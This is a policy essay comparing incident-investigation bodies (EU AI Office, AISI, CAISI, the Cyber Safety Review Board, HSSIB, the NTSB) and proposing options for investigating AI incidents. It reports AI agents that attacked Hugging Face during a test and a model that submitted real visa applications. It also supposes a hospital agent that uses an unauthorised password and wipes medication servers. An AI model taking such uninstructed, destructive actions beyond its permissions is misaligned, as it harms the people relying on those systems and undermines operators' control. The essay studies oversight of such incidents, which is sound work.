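Developers can be fined for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access for an evaluation, as well as for unsafe models. AISI has no similar power. The maximum fine depends on the developer's turnover in the previous year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so 3% would be roughly $400 million.

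As of early December, the AI Office does not appear to have publicly used these powers on an incident. They had started only four months earlier, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

### How the powers would work after an incident

The copying of four private code repositories in the Hugging Face attack may not qualify as a serious incident under the AI Act. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A failed attack like the one in AISI's test probably wouldn't qualify either, since the Act has no general duty to report near misses.

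A voluntary code of practice fills some of this gap. The Commission published the code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and asks for a root cause analysis. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies submit, so the public wouldn't necessarily know if OpenAI had filed such a report in July.

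Article 2 of the AI Act is a bigger difficulty because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so its lawyers could argue that the Act didn't apply to those agents. The Office would have a stronger claim to information about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released.

Even in a clear case, the Office would lack some of the powers an investigator wants. Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly allow it to summon an employee for an interview, and they contain no separate power to order a company to preserve a model after an incident. The Office also requests information to find out whether a developer complied with the Act or whether a model poses a risk to the EU as a whole, rather than to help others learn from an accident, which can happen even when a company follows every rule.

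### Why the power to fine can cost an investigator candour

The threat of a fine helps the Office get documents. If it asked OpenAI for its internal records from 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue, OpenAI would have a strong reason to find all of them and not to alter any. METR, which could not impose fines, had to notice for itself that its first set of transcripts was incomplete.

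The records might show who saw the alert and what they decided, but probably not why it seemed harmless. Perhaps the engineer had seen ten similar alerts that week, or was afraid of delaying a project. People are less likely to volunteer this when it could become evidence that their employer broke the law.

EU law reflects this tension in competition cases, where the Commission has long had powers to demand information and impose fines. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission can demand a company's existing documents but can't force it to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement. If the courts applied the same rule to the AI Act, the Office could demand documents but would still depend on companies' voluntary cooperation for much of the explanation.

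The threat of a fine can also change what a company writes down. An engineer's frank note on what went wrong is useful to colleagues, but a regulator may later read it. Some companies would respond by having lawyers run the internal review, which makes it easier to keep the results confidential.

Anthropic's July report, which included a quick explanation that the company later withdrew, shows what might be lost. If Anthropic had faced a fine of up to 3% of its turnover for giving a regulator incorrect information, it might have checked its first account more carefully. It might also have waited months to give one, or disclosed the incidents without trying to explain them.

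## Earlier investigation bodies that lacked powers or independence

Governments faced the same choices about powers and independence when they set up bodies to investigate cyber-attacks, medical errors and plane crashes. Several of these bodies started out weak, inside a ministry or a health service, and some later got their own legislation. The US Cyber Safety Review Board never got its own legislation, and a new administration dismissed its members within a day of taking office.

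### A cyber board that had to ask for its evidence

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers used software from SolarWinds to get into US government agencies. It had 15 unpaid members, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its chair was Rob Silvers, a DHS under secretary, and its deputy chair was Heather Adkins, a Google executive.

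The president, the homeland security secretary or the head of DHS's cyber agency, CISA, chose the Cyber Safety Review Board's cases. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies and agencies to answer its questions voluntarily (CISA, *Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Biden could set up the board by executive order, but only Congress could give it its own budget or the power to compel evidence.

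### The Microsoft investigation

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They had somehow obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had planned to retire in 2021. The key, combined with another flaw, let them into almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. In August, DHS asked the board to investigate.

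Microsoft held most of the evidence about the key, so the Cyber Safety Review Board was in much the same position as METR at OpenAI. According to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft cooperated fully, with briefings and written submissions from November 2023 onwards.

The board heard from 20 organisations, not only Microsoft. The State Department had discovered the intrusion in its own logs, and the FBI and the National Security Agency had information about the hackers. Amazon, Google and Oracle also took part, and by comparing cloud providers the board could show that Microsoft lacked safeguards its competitors had. The comparison gave the board a standard to judge Microsoft by, even though no regulation set one.

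The board also got Microsoft to correct a false explanation. In September 2023 the company had published a probable account of how the hackers stole the key. It admitted to the board in November that the account was inaccurate, but left it online and didn't correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked several times when it would. The board's report was finalized eight days later.

The board concluded in its report that the intrusion "should never have happened" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft said it would carry out all the board's recommendations. None of the outside inquiries into the 2026 AI incidents has published such a broad judgement of a company's management, so a board can achieve a lot without subpoenas if the company cooperates.

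But nobody established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still didn't know nine months after the discovery. A subpoena might not have helped, since it can't produce records that no longer exist. The board recommended that cloud providers keep logs of access to customers' data for at least six months.

The board could include non-public information in its public reports only with permission from whoever the information concerned, according to Herr (2024), *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, testimony to a Senate committee. Companies often bring in lawyers as soon as they discover an incident, to keep their findings out of later lawsuits. Sharing those findings with the board could weaken that protection, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*.

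This case is probably the best guide to an AI investigation because the evidence was digital and a technology company held most of it. But the board had witnesses that an AI investigator may lack. The State Department could describe the attack from its own records, as Hugging Face could in July 2026, whereas in other AI incidents the developer noticed first.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill out failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The department would have had the forms, but only Anthropic had the transcripts that could explain why the model sent them.

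Competitors would also be less useful to an investigator. Google DeepMind could describe how it isolates its own tests, which would help show whether OpenAI's precautions were poor, but it couldn't explain why OpenAI's model attacked anyone.

### Recusals and rival companies

Every member of the board had to file a detailed financial disclosure report. Career ethics lawyers at DHS decided who had to step aside from a case, for example because it involved their employer's products or a competitor's. ProPublica reported that three of the seven private-sector members, including Adkins, withdrew from the Microsoft review. Three government members also withdrew, and their agencies sent replacements. DHS wouldn't say why the officials had withdrawn.

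Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, still complained to Congress about competitors on the board and warned that other companies might cooperate less than Microsoft had. The recusals largely address his complaint as it applies to this case, although Google gave evidence. They also left the board with only four private-sector members, so it lost some of the current industry knowledge that such members were mainly appointed to provide.

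The same rule would be a bigger problem in AI, because many of the people who can analyse an advanced model work for a few developers that all compete with one another. An inquiry into OpenAI that excluded staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would have few experts left to choose from.

Critics wanted a more professional board. Wheeler (2024), who runs a cybersecurity company, told the same Senate committee in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* that if air crash investigations worked like the board's, the investigators would include the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive. Wheeler wanted full-time members, technical staff and subpoena power. Herr, of the Atlantic Council think tank, suggested making half the members full-time and noted that the board had only five full-time employees.

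Silvers replied that a new agency would be very expensive, take years to build and draw scarce experts away from the rest of government. That objection is stronger for AI because the shortage of experts is probably worse.

### The attack the board never reviewed

Biden's order had required the board to start with the SolarWinds attack. DHS instead assigned it a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Silvers said others had already studied the SolarWinds attack closely. But ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had known about a flaw the Russian hackers used and had refused to fix it, and no public government review had examined this.

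Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, feared that the board had avoided the SolarWinds case because it would have had to document serious negligence by the government. Herr said another possible reason was that the board couldn't have got the evidence without a subpoena. DHS denied that a SolarWinds review would necessarily have exposed the weaknesses behind the 2023 attack.

Officials from agencies that might have been at fault held a majority on the board, and officials in the same department had chosen a different case. This made it hard to dispel the suspicion that someone was protecting an agency, though there is no proof of that. An AI board would face a similar problem if it needed a minister's permission to investigate an incident in a government institute's own tests.

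The Biden administration proposed a law to make the board permanent and give it a limited subpoena power, which only its federal members could have voted to use. Herr liked that the proposal would have barred penalties and lawsuits against a company based on information it gave voluntarily, but not on information the board had to subpoena. Companies would therefore have had a reason to cooperate before the board issued a subpoena.

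The technology industry was less keen. The Washington Times (2024) reported that John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said there would still be an apparent conflict of interest if a board with private-sector members could subpoena those members' competitors. Miller also thought the power would damage companies' working relationships with federal cyber officials. By the summer of 2024, nobody in Congress had introduced the bill.

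### The dismissals of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees in a memo that cited the department's commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". According to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), this removed all non-government members of the department's cyber review board.

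The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies in the US and elsewhere. The hackers had targeted people close to Trump. The memo covered every DHS advisory committee, so it probably wasn't aimed at this investigation, but the investigation stopped anyway. In a letter that May, four senators described it as "effectively terminated" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025).

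Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee, defended the move, saying that the board's members were the previous administration's appointees and that the new leadership should have the chance to decide whether the board was the best way to examine such attacks. A letter on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers, but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss people before qualified replacements were ready.

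A senior DHS official promised in February 2025 that the board would return "at the right time", according to MeriTalk. It had apparently not returned by November 2026, when lawmakers proposed the new cyber and AI review board that DiMolfetta reported on.

A law could have required somebody to finish the investigation, though it would not have guaranteed the members their seats. Neither AISI nor CAISI has such a law, so a new government could stop one of their investigations just as easily.

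### Why England's health investigators got a statute

The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) began work in 2017, investigating serious harm to patients in England without assigning blame. It was part of NHS Improvement, which supervised the National Health Service hospitals that HSIB investigated.

The UK government gave several reasons for changing this. Its *Health Services Safety Investigations Body Impact Assessment* says that local NHS organisations were carrying out about 20,000 investigations of serious incidents a year, and that the quality of these investigations was inconsistent. HSIB was meant to help the whole service learn from mistakes, but without legislation nobody could guarantee its independence, its powers or the confidentiality of what staff told it. In a separate policy paper, the government argued that independence would help patients, families and staff trust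 the investigators.

Staff had good reason to be careful, because a nurse who admits to giving the wrong drug may have to answer to an employer, a professional regulator and a court. Weaver and Cameron (2022), in *What does 'safe space' mean for safety investigations in the NHS?*, described "a blame culture of paranoia and defensiveness" that often hindered investigations. Both worked for HSIB, so they had an interest in the new law but also knew how interviews went without it.

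Parliament passed the Health and Care Act in 2022, and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced HSIB on 1 October 2023. The table shows the main changes.

| | HSIB (2017 to 2023) | HSSIB (from October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside the health service | A separate public body with its own statute |
| Getting evidence | No statutory power to compel it | Can seize items and make people speak to investigators |
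| What witnesses say | No statutory protection | Unauthorised disclosure is a crime |
| Private healthcare | Outside its remit | Within its remit |

*HSIB will become HSSIB in Oct 2023* (2023), a summary by the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, describes the new body's powers. Personnel Today reported that the body has a wider remit and still answers to the health secretary. Its independence is therefore limited, though it no longer belongs to the service it investigates.

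### How "safe space" works

The legal protection for evidence, known as "safe space", covers non-public information, documents and equipment that HSSIB holds for an investigation. Before the change, HSIB explained that outsiders would need the chief investigator's consent or a High Court order to get this material, and that the court would have to weigh the public benefit. Exceptions include disclosure to deal with a safety risk or a suspected crime. HSSIB's findings are also inadmissible in legal proceedings, according to MDU Journal, a publication for doctors.

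HSSIB can make a nurse answer questions and can normally keep the answers from the nurse's employer. The EU AI Office does not have both of these powers.

Safe space has a drawback for the people who were harmed. HSIB had also investigated cases in which mothers or babies died or babies suffered severe brain injuries, and those cases moved to a different programme in 2023. Boyes Turner's *HSSIB takes over HSIB’s patient safety investigations* attributes the move to safe space, which it says made HSSIB's process unsuitable for these cases. Bereaved parents want to know everything about their own case, and safe space would keep some of it from them.

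No published study appears to show that staff have been more candid since the change in October 2023, or that hospitals have become safer as a result. Such a study would be difficult because researchers can't easily find out what earlier witnesses held back. The case for safe space still rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on the experience of other industries.

The new arrangement may not last either. In July 2025, Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient safety recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. The move would save money and reduce duplication, but the investigators would again work in the same organisation as people whose decisions they might have to criticise.

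Protected testimony would help AI investigators answer questions about people. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June might explain themselves more freely if neither a court nor their managers could learn what they said. It would help less with questions about the model, because legal protection doesn't change what transcripts and training records contain.

Safe space rules could also make the technical findings harder to check. Many doctors can judge a report on a drug error without seeing the interviews, but few outsiders can judge an analysis of a model, and those who can usually need the model's transcripts. A rule that protected interviews but let researchers see edited transcripts would suit AI better than one that protected everything an investigator held.

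### Why Congress moved the transport board out of its department

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other major transport accidents. It began work in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies aircraft and writes the safety rules for airlines. The NTSB often had to examine the FAA's part in an accident, as Herr noted, so it was judging another agency in its own department.

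The DC-10 airliner shows why this mattered. In 1972 a DC-10's cargo door blew off in flight, and the NTSB recommended design changes. The FAA let the manufacturer make them voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 another DC-10's cargo door failed near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. To explain a crash like that properly, an investigator has to be able to say that the regulator made a mistake.

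Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act later that year, and the NTSB left the department in 1975. Congress reasoned in the act that the board's work would sometimes require it to criticize other agencies, and that only a "totally separate and independent" body could do this properly.

The president nominates the NTSB's five members for fixed terms, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to one party. The board has hundreds of staff, a budget from Congress and subpoena power. It can't fine a company or change a safety rule, so it has no rules of its own to defend when it investigates a crash. It makes recommendations and tracks whether industry and government follow them.

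Legal independence doesn't remove political pressure. Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on agency officials further weakens such legal protections. But the NTSB kept investigating after Brown left because its professional staff, budget and legal duties remained, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board had very little left once its members had gone.

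The comparison with AI is useful but incomplete. AISI and CAISI do not certify models as the FAA certifies aircraft, so they have only their earlier tests to defend, not certification decisions, though CAISI's department also promotes the industry. Aviation investigators can also draw on experience from a century of crashes, while an AI board would have to develop its methods as the models changed every few months.

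### How manufacturers help without writing the findings

Because the NTSB doesn't employ an expert on every engine and control system, it invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to join its crash investigations as "parties". The parties typically include the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right.

The parties send engineers and other specialists, who work in groups on subjects such as the engines or the flight controls. An NTSB investigator leads each group. The parties can't send lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents claimants. The specialists help examine the wreckage and check that their group's factual notes are accurate.

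A manufacturer such as Boeing can explain to the NTSB how a door plug works, but it does not then analyse the facts or decide whether it was at fault. NTSB staff do the analysis and draft the report, and the board's members vote on the probable cause. The manufacturer can propose its own findings in writing, but the board publishes that submission separately and can reject it.

The parties also have to keep the evidence confidential until the board releases it. Boeing broke this rule in June 2024, when it gave reporters unreleased information about the panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines plane that January. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation, subpoenaed the company to appear at a hearing, and barred it from questioning the other participants there. The board could do this because it had other ways to get evidence. METR would have struggled to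 discipline OpenAI like this, because OpenAI could have ended the inquiry.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, criticised the system in a study for the NTSB in the late 1990s. It warned that manufacturers who help to establish the facts may later face lawsuits over the same crash, so they have a reason to steer investigators away from a design fault. RAND wanted the board to rely more on experts with no stake in the result.

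That risk would be greater in AI. After a plane crash, investigators can collect the wreckage themselves, read the flight recorders in the NTSB's own laboratory, and get radar data from another source. If OpenAI joined an inquiry as a party, it would supply most of the evidence as well as the expertise, and others would struggle to notice what it had left out.

The parties in a crash investigation also check each other's claims. The airline may blame the engine, the engine maker may blame maintenance, and each has engineers who can spot a weak argument. AISI and Anthropic similarly had partly opposing interests after the July attack. But when a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, there may be no second party with both the knowledge and a reason to dispute the company's account.

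AI investigations could be simpler than crash investigations in one respect. If a crash turns out to be a deliberate crime, the NTSB hands the investigation to the police or the FBI. When an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to, there may be no criminal to pursue, so safety investigators are less likely to have to hand over the investigation.

### An independent branch inside a British ministry

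Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) shows that an investigation body can be independent while remaining part of a ministry. It belongs to the Department for Transport, but the law lets its inspectors enter a crash site, take evidence and question witnesses, and bars them from taking outside instructions on how to conduct an investigation. The law also requires them to publish their reports. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, is a separate organisation with its own management.

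The High Court has protected what witnesses tell accident investigators. After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people, the police asked the court for the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's evidence about the pilot. In 2016 the court released cockpit film but refused to release what the pilot had told the investigators, partly because doing so might lead other witnesses to say less after future accidents. The police could still investigate, but they had to do their own interviews.

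The NTSB often publishes transcripts of its interviews, but the law protects people by preventing anyone from using its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Publishing transcripts gives witnesses less privacy than the British system does, but it lets outsiders check more of the board's work, which would be an advantage in AI investigations.

The AAIB's example weakens the argument that AISI can't investigate independently because it is part of a government department. Parliament could give AISI similar guarantees without moving it. But even with a law against ministerial interference, AISI would still test new models before release and depend on their developers for early access. The AAIB doesn't test new aircraft before airlines buy them or depend on manufacturers such as Airbus for early access.

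## Ways to divide the work between an institute and a separate board

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the people who wanted an official investigation disagreed about who should conduct it. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition asked the administration to investigate with the support of independent auditors. Public Citizen's open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), called on Congress to do it.

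Governments could organize investigations of future incidents in at least four ways. An institute could lead, or a separate board could lead and use the institute as its laboratory. Private investigators could do the work under government rules, or an agency with security powers could take charge. Researchers have published proposals that bear on all four, but several are mainly about reporting or testing.

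### The institute leads

CAISI or AISI could start investigating an incident at once, whereas a new board would first need a law, a budget and staff. An institute that found the cause could also change its own tests within days.

Even so, two plans for a much larger CAISI don't include this role. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommended making CAISI the government's lead on AI risks and funding it properly. The report listed a mechanism for reviewing incidents as a separate recommendation, and its summary doesn't assign that mechanism to CAISI.

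The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, published a more expensive plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It proposes a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff and a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. The CAISI+ director could warn the president directly about an AI emergency, but a warning about the danger wouldn't explain its cause. On investigations, the plan only recommends that the White House study whether new powers are necessary, including subpoena power like the NTSB's.

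### A separate board leads and the institute is its laboratory

A board would avoid the institute's conflicts of interest, and it could still use the institute's skills by asking it to run experiments.

Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. Their paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, is mostly about reporting. They wrote it for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, when both institutes were only months old.

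Two lawyers reached a similar position after the Hugging Face attack. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued for better information-sharing requirements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. By September, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wanted a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony. It would investigate only when clear triggers were met, limit itself to the incident, and protect some confidential information. They named METR as the outside partner, so using CAISI as the laboratory would be an addition to their plan.

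Research on other industries gives some support to a board that can't punish anyone. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared how incidents are reported in nine industries. They didn't study who should investigate incidents, but they found that reporters may trust an agency more if it has no regulatory powers. They also noted that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators themselves look bad.

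An AI board would need limits on its workload. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). An AI board couldn't investigate every near miss. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

An American board would also have a constitutional problem. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposed a regulator rather than an investigation board, but thought Congress probably could no longer make such a body independent of the president. The president could publicly promise not to dismiss its members without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. Britain doesn't have this problem, since Parliament has already protected air accident investigators inside a ministry.

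### Private investigators work under government rules

METR has shown that a private team can start quickly. Government rules could fix some of the weaknesses in its position by no longer letting a developer decide whether an outside investigation takes place or which records the investigators can see.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training and internal tests. Existing rules did little after the Hugging Face attack. California officials said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent external investigation.

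The rules would have to specify who chooses and pays the investigator. If the developer does both, it can pick someone who won't ask awkward questions. A public body could instead assign investigators from an approved list and charge the developer a standard fee.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. The worry about political control also applies to incident investigations, though the proposal isn't about incidents.

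### An agency with security powers leads

If an AI agent is attacking a power grid, somebody has to stop it before anyone studies the cause. A security agency may be able to stop the attack, handle classified evidence and give orders to a reluctant company.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out the most detailed version. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then contain the danger, examine the model and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

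Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, didn't say which agency should do this and left the agency's technical capacity outside the paper's scope. That is a large omission, because an agency without its own experts would have to borrow them from CAISI or the developers.

The Trump administration has moved part of the way in this direction. In October 2026, its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design the process, Hoefer reported. NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA then published voluntary practices for companies, including preserving evidence, keeping logs that are hard to alter and finding root causes. The measures Hoefer describes create reporting channels and guidance for companies' own investigations, but no outside investigator.

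### A hospital incident under each option

Suppose an American hospital uses an AI agent to maintain its computers. When an update fails, the agent tries to finish it by using an administrator's password that nobody gave it and wiping the servers that hold the medication records. Staff work from paper for two days and postpone surgeries. CAISI had tested the agent's underlying model before release and found no similar behavior.

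The table shows who would act at each step and on what authority. The CAISI entries are based on the present voluntary system. The other options would need new laws or rules.

| Step | CAISI leads | Board leads | Private investigators | Security agency leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer may tell CAISI | Developer and hospital must tell the board | Developer must tell a regulator, which orders an inquiry | Developer must tell the agency within 24 hours |
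| Preserving evidence | CAISI asks | Board orders it | Rules list what the developer must keep | Agency orders it |
| Replay experiments | CAISI, with the developer's consent | CAISI, using the board's legal access | Investigators, using access the rules guarantee | Agency staff or borrowed experts |
| Interviews | Voluntary | Board can compel and protect testimony | Voluntary, unless the rules require cooperation | Agency can compel them |
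| Training records | Voluntary | Board can subpoena them | Developer must share what the rules specify | Agency can demand them |
| Drafting | CAISI staff | Board staff | Investigators | Agency staff |
| Publication | Commerce Department can stop it | Law sets a deadline | Rules require a public version | Agency decides what is secret |
| Follow-up | CAISI retests later models | Board recommends and tracks changes | Regulator checks the fixes | Agency orders changes |

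### The first hours

The hospital would notice the failure first, and the developer might not hear about it for days. Wei and Heim note that American hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, so a state health official could know before anyone at CAISI. If only developers had to report, the report would therefore come late, whether it went to a regulator or a security agency. A board that could take reports from hospitals would have the advantage of learning about the failure sooner.

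A new duty to report AI incidents could add to the confusion over reporting. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies. A single contact point would help. The US Coast Guard already runs one for events such as pollution and rail accidents, and it passes each report to the right agency.

State AI laws might not help either. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. They want standard reporting protocols and agencies that can check the reports, but they don't propose an investigator.

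It would also be unclear on the first night what kind of incident this was. The October federal guidance defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker had hidden instructions in the hospital's update, the attacker would be the main cause and the definition wouldn't apply. A security agency might take the case as a suspected foreign attack and keep a board away from the evidence for weeks, so the law should let both start immediately.

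Ortega's definition has a different gap. The developer might say it had nothing to report because its national security case contained no claim about maintaining hospital computers. Ortega recognised that developers would have a reason to make few claims, and suggested that the agency review these documents before release.

Meanwhile, the hospital's technicians would want to rebuild the servers, and they'd be right to put patients first, but somebody should copy the disks before the rebuild. CAISI has no authority over the hospital, so it could only ask for the copies. A board could order them if it had someone available that night. Rules requiring developers to preserve evidence would apply automatically, before anyone had appointed a private investigator, but they wouldn't protect the hospital's own logs.

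A security agency could fail here too, because its first job is to contain the incident. In Ortega's worked example of a phishing attack on an electricity grid, the agency starts looking for the root cause 20 days after the attack is reported. A hospital could erase most of the useful traces in that time.

Requests without clear powers behind them may not be enough to obtain evidence. US states demanded that OpenAI preserve records of the Hugging Face breach, according to Forkast. Representative Greg Casar separately asked OpenAI for logs in August, but the company's reply three weeks later didn't include them. Casar called the reply insufficient in a second letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Public letters from a congressman can embarrass a company, but these haven't gotten the logs to the investigation.

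### Finding the cause

CAISI would have a head start on the replay experiments, but it would also be testing its own work. If the model wiped the servers in 40 of 100 ordinary maintenance tasks, people would ask why CAISI had missed the problem. A team worried about that criticism might choose a scenario so unusual that the failure looked impossible to predict.

A board could reduce that risk by choosing its own starting points and edits and asking METR to repeat a sample. The board would need a few technical experts of its own, or it would end up approving whatever CAISI suggested.

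Investigators outside government might not have a safe place to run the model. FAS argues that hosting a developer's model weights requires computers secure enough to resist attacks by a hostile state. It cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for testing, which is a small number by industry standards but a large one for a nonprofit.

A security agency may have suitable computers but little experience in finding out why a model acted as it did. In Ortega's example, the investigators have to find out how an attacker got past a filter. It is harder to find out why a model used a password when nobody had attacked the model or asked it to use the password.

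The interviews should include the hospital's technicians, the developer's engineers and CAISI's testers. CAISI would be a poor choice to question its own testers. Private investigators could conduct the interviews, but a technician who feared dismissal might refuse to talk to them. A security agency could insist on an interview, but the technician would probably bring a lawyer.

A board with protected testimony is most likely to get a frank answer. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court. The survey concerned voluntary reporting by doctors, so its findings may not fully apply to interviews with AI engineers.

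No option guarantees that investigators would get useful training records. CAISI could ask for them, but the developer could decline. If the law limited a board's investigation to the incident, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, the law should explicitly include training records, or the developer could call them irrelevant. Rules for private investigators should also include these records, and should require strict confidentiality because the investigators may also work with the developer's competitors. Ortega's proposed access covers the model, documents and technical results, but doesn't specifically mention training data.

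### From the draft to the repairs

An honest report on the hospital incident would need a chapter on CAISI's pre-release test, and CAISI shouldn't write it. A board could write it and publish CAISI's objections alongside, as the NTSB does with submissions from manufacturers. Private investigators could also write it, provided neither CAISI nor the developer could insist on softer wording. A security agency might judge CAISI fairly but leave out its own mistakes, such as its duty officer ignoring a report.

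CAISI would probably fail at the publication stage under the present administration. A legal deadline for publication would protect a board better, though officials could still dispute redactions. Private investigators would need rules that override any confidentiality clause in their contract with the developer.

A security agency might keep its whole report secret, even though other hospitals would need to know what went wrong. Under Ortega's plan, other AI companies could learn about the problem through orders to change their safeguards, but a hospital that had given its own agent too many permissions wouldn't receive such an order.

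Whoever led the investigation should have CAISI help with the follow-up, because it could test whether the next version of the model still took passwords. A board could recommend changes but not enforce them. If private investigators did the work, someone in government would have to check the fixes after the investigators left. GovAI recommends this kind of follow-up.

The security agency could order repairs fastest. Ortega models the plan partly on the NTSB, but unlike the NTSB, this agency could make its recommendations binding. If a required safeguard later failed in another hospital, the agency would be investigating its own order. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning from accidents with holding companies accountable, because the two goals often call for opposite designs.

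### Safeguards for an institute that takes part

A board would do better than CAISI at most of these steps after the first day, but it would still need a laboratory. Until a board exists, an institute may have to lead some investigations. Four safeguards would make its findings easier to trust.

**Recusal.** The original testers and the manager who approved their results should stay out of the analysis. They should hand over their test plans, transcripts and internal warnings on the first day, so nobody can alter them later. If CAISI had too few other experts, it could borrow some from AISI. But the two institutes often test the same models, so CAISI should also have an agreement with an outside group.

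The institute and the developer should agree before any incident on which model versions, logs and reasoning the investigators will get, and for how long. The developer should also promise that a critical report won't affect access to its next model. If the agreement isn't binding, the institute could at least regularly publish how much access it receives.

The terms should include a right to publish and a closed list of reasons for removing material, such as personal data or a security flaw that the developer hasn't fixed. Someone other than the developer or a minister should settle disputes by a fixed date.

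**Outside review.** If outside review applied whenever an institute had tested the model, it would cover a large share of incidents with leading models. A sensible rule would have two levels. An outsider should lead the investigation when the incident happened during the institute's own work, as in AISI's July test. When the institute has only tested the model, an outsider could check the replays and the chapter on the earlier test.

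The institute shouldn't choose that outsider or set the scope alone, as AISI was in a position to do when it approached METR. The Government Accountability Office could make the appointment in the US, and a parliamentary committee could do so in Britain.

### Incidents outside an institute's expertise

Suppose a state uses an AI system to check benefit claims, and the system wrongly stops payments to disabled people more often than to others. Neither AISI nor CAISI would be a natural choice to lead the investigation, because AISI's remit doesn't cover bias and Tech Policy Press describes CAISI as largely focused on national security risks.

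A single wrong decision may look like an ordinary mistake, and replaying it might reveal very little. An investigator would have to compare thousands of decisions, find out how often caseworkers overruled the system, and know discrimination law. The most useful witnesses might be claimants who had tried to appeal. An institute could help if the system used a language model that behaved strangely, but only as a technical adviser.

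Wei and Heim found that most incident reporting systems don't handle both safety problems and violations of people's rights. A board with a broad remit, like the one Dixon and Frase proposed, could take both kinds of case if it used different experts for each.

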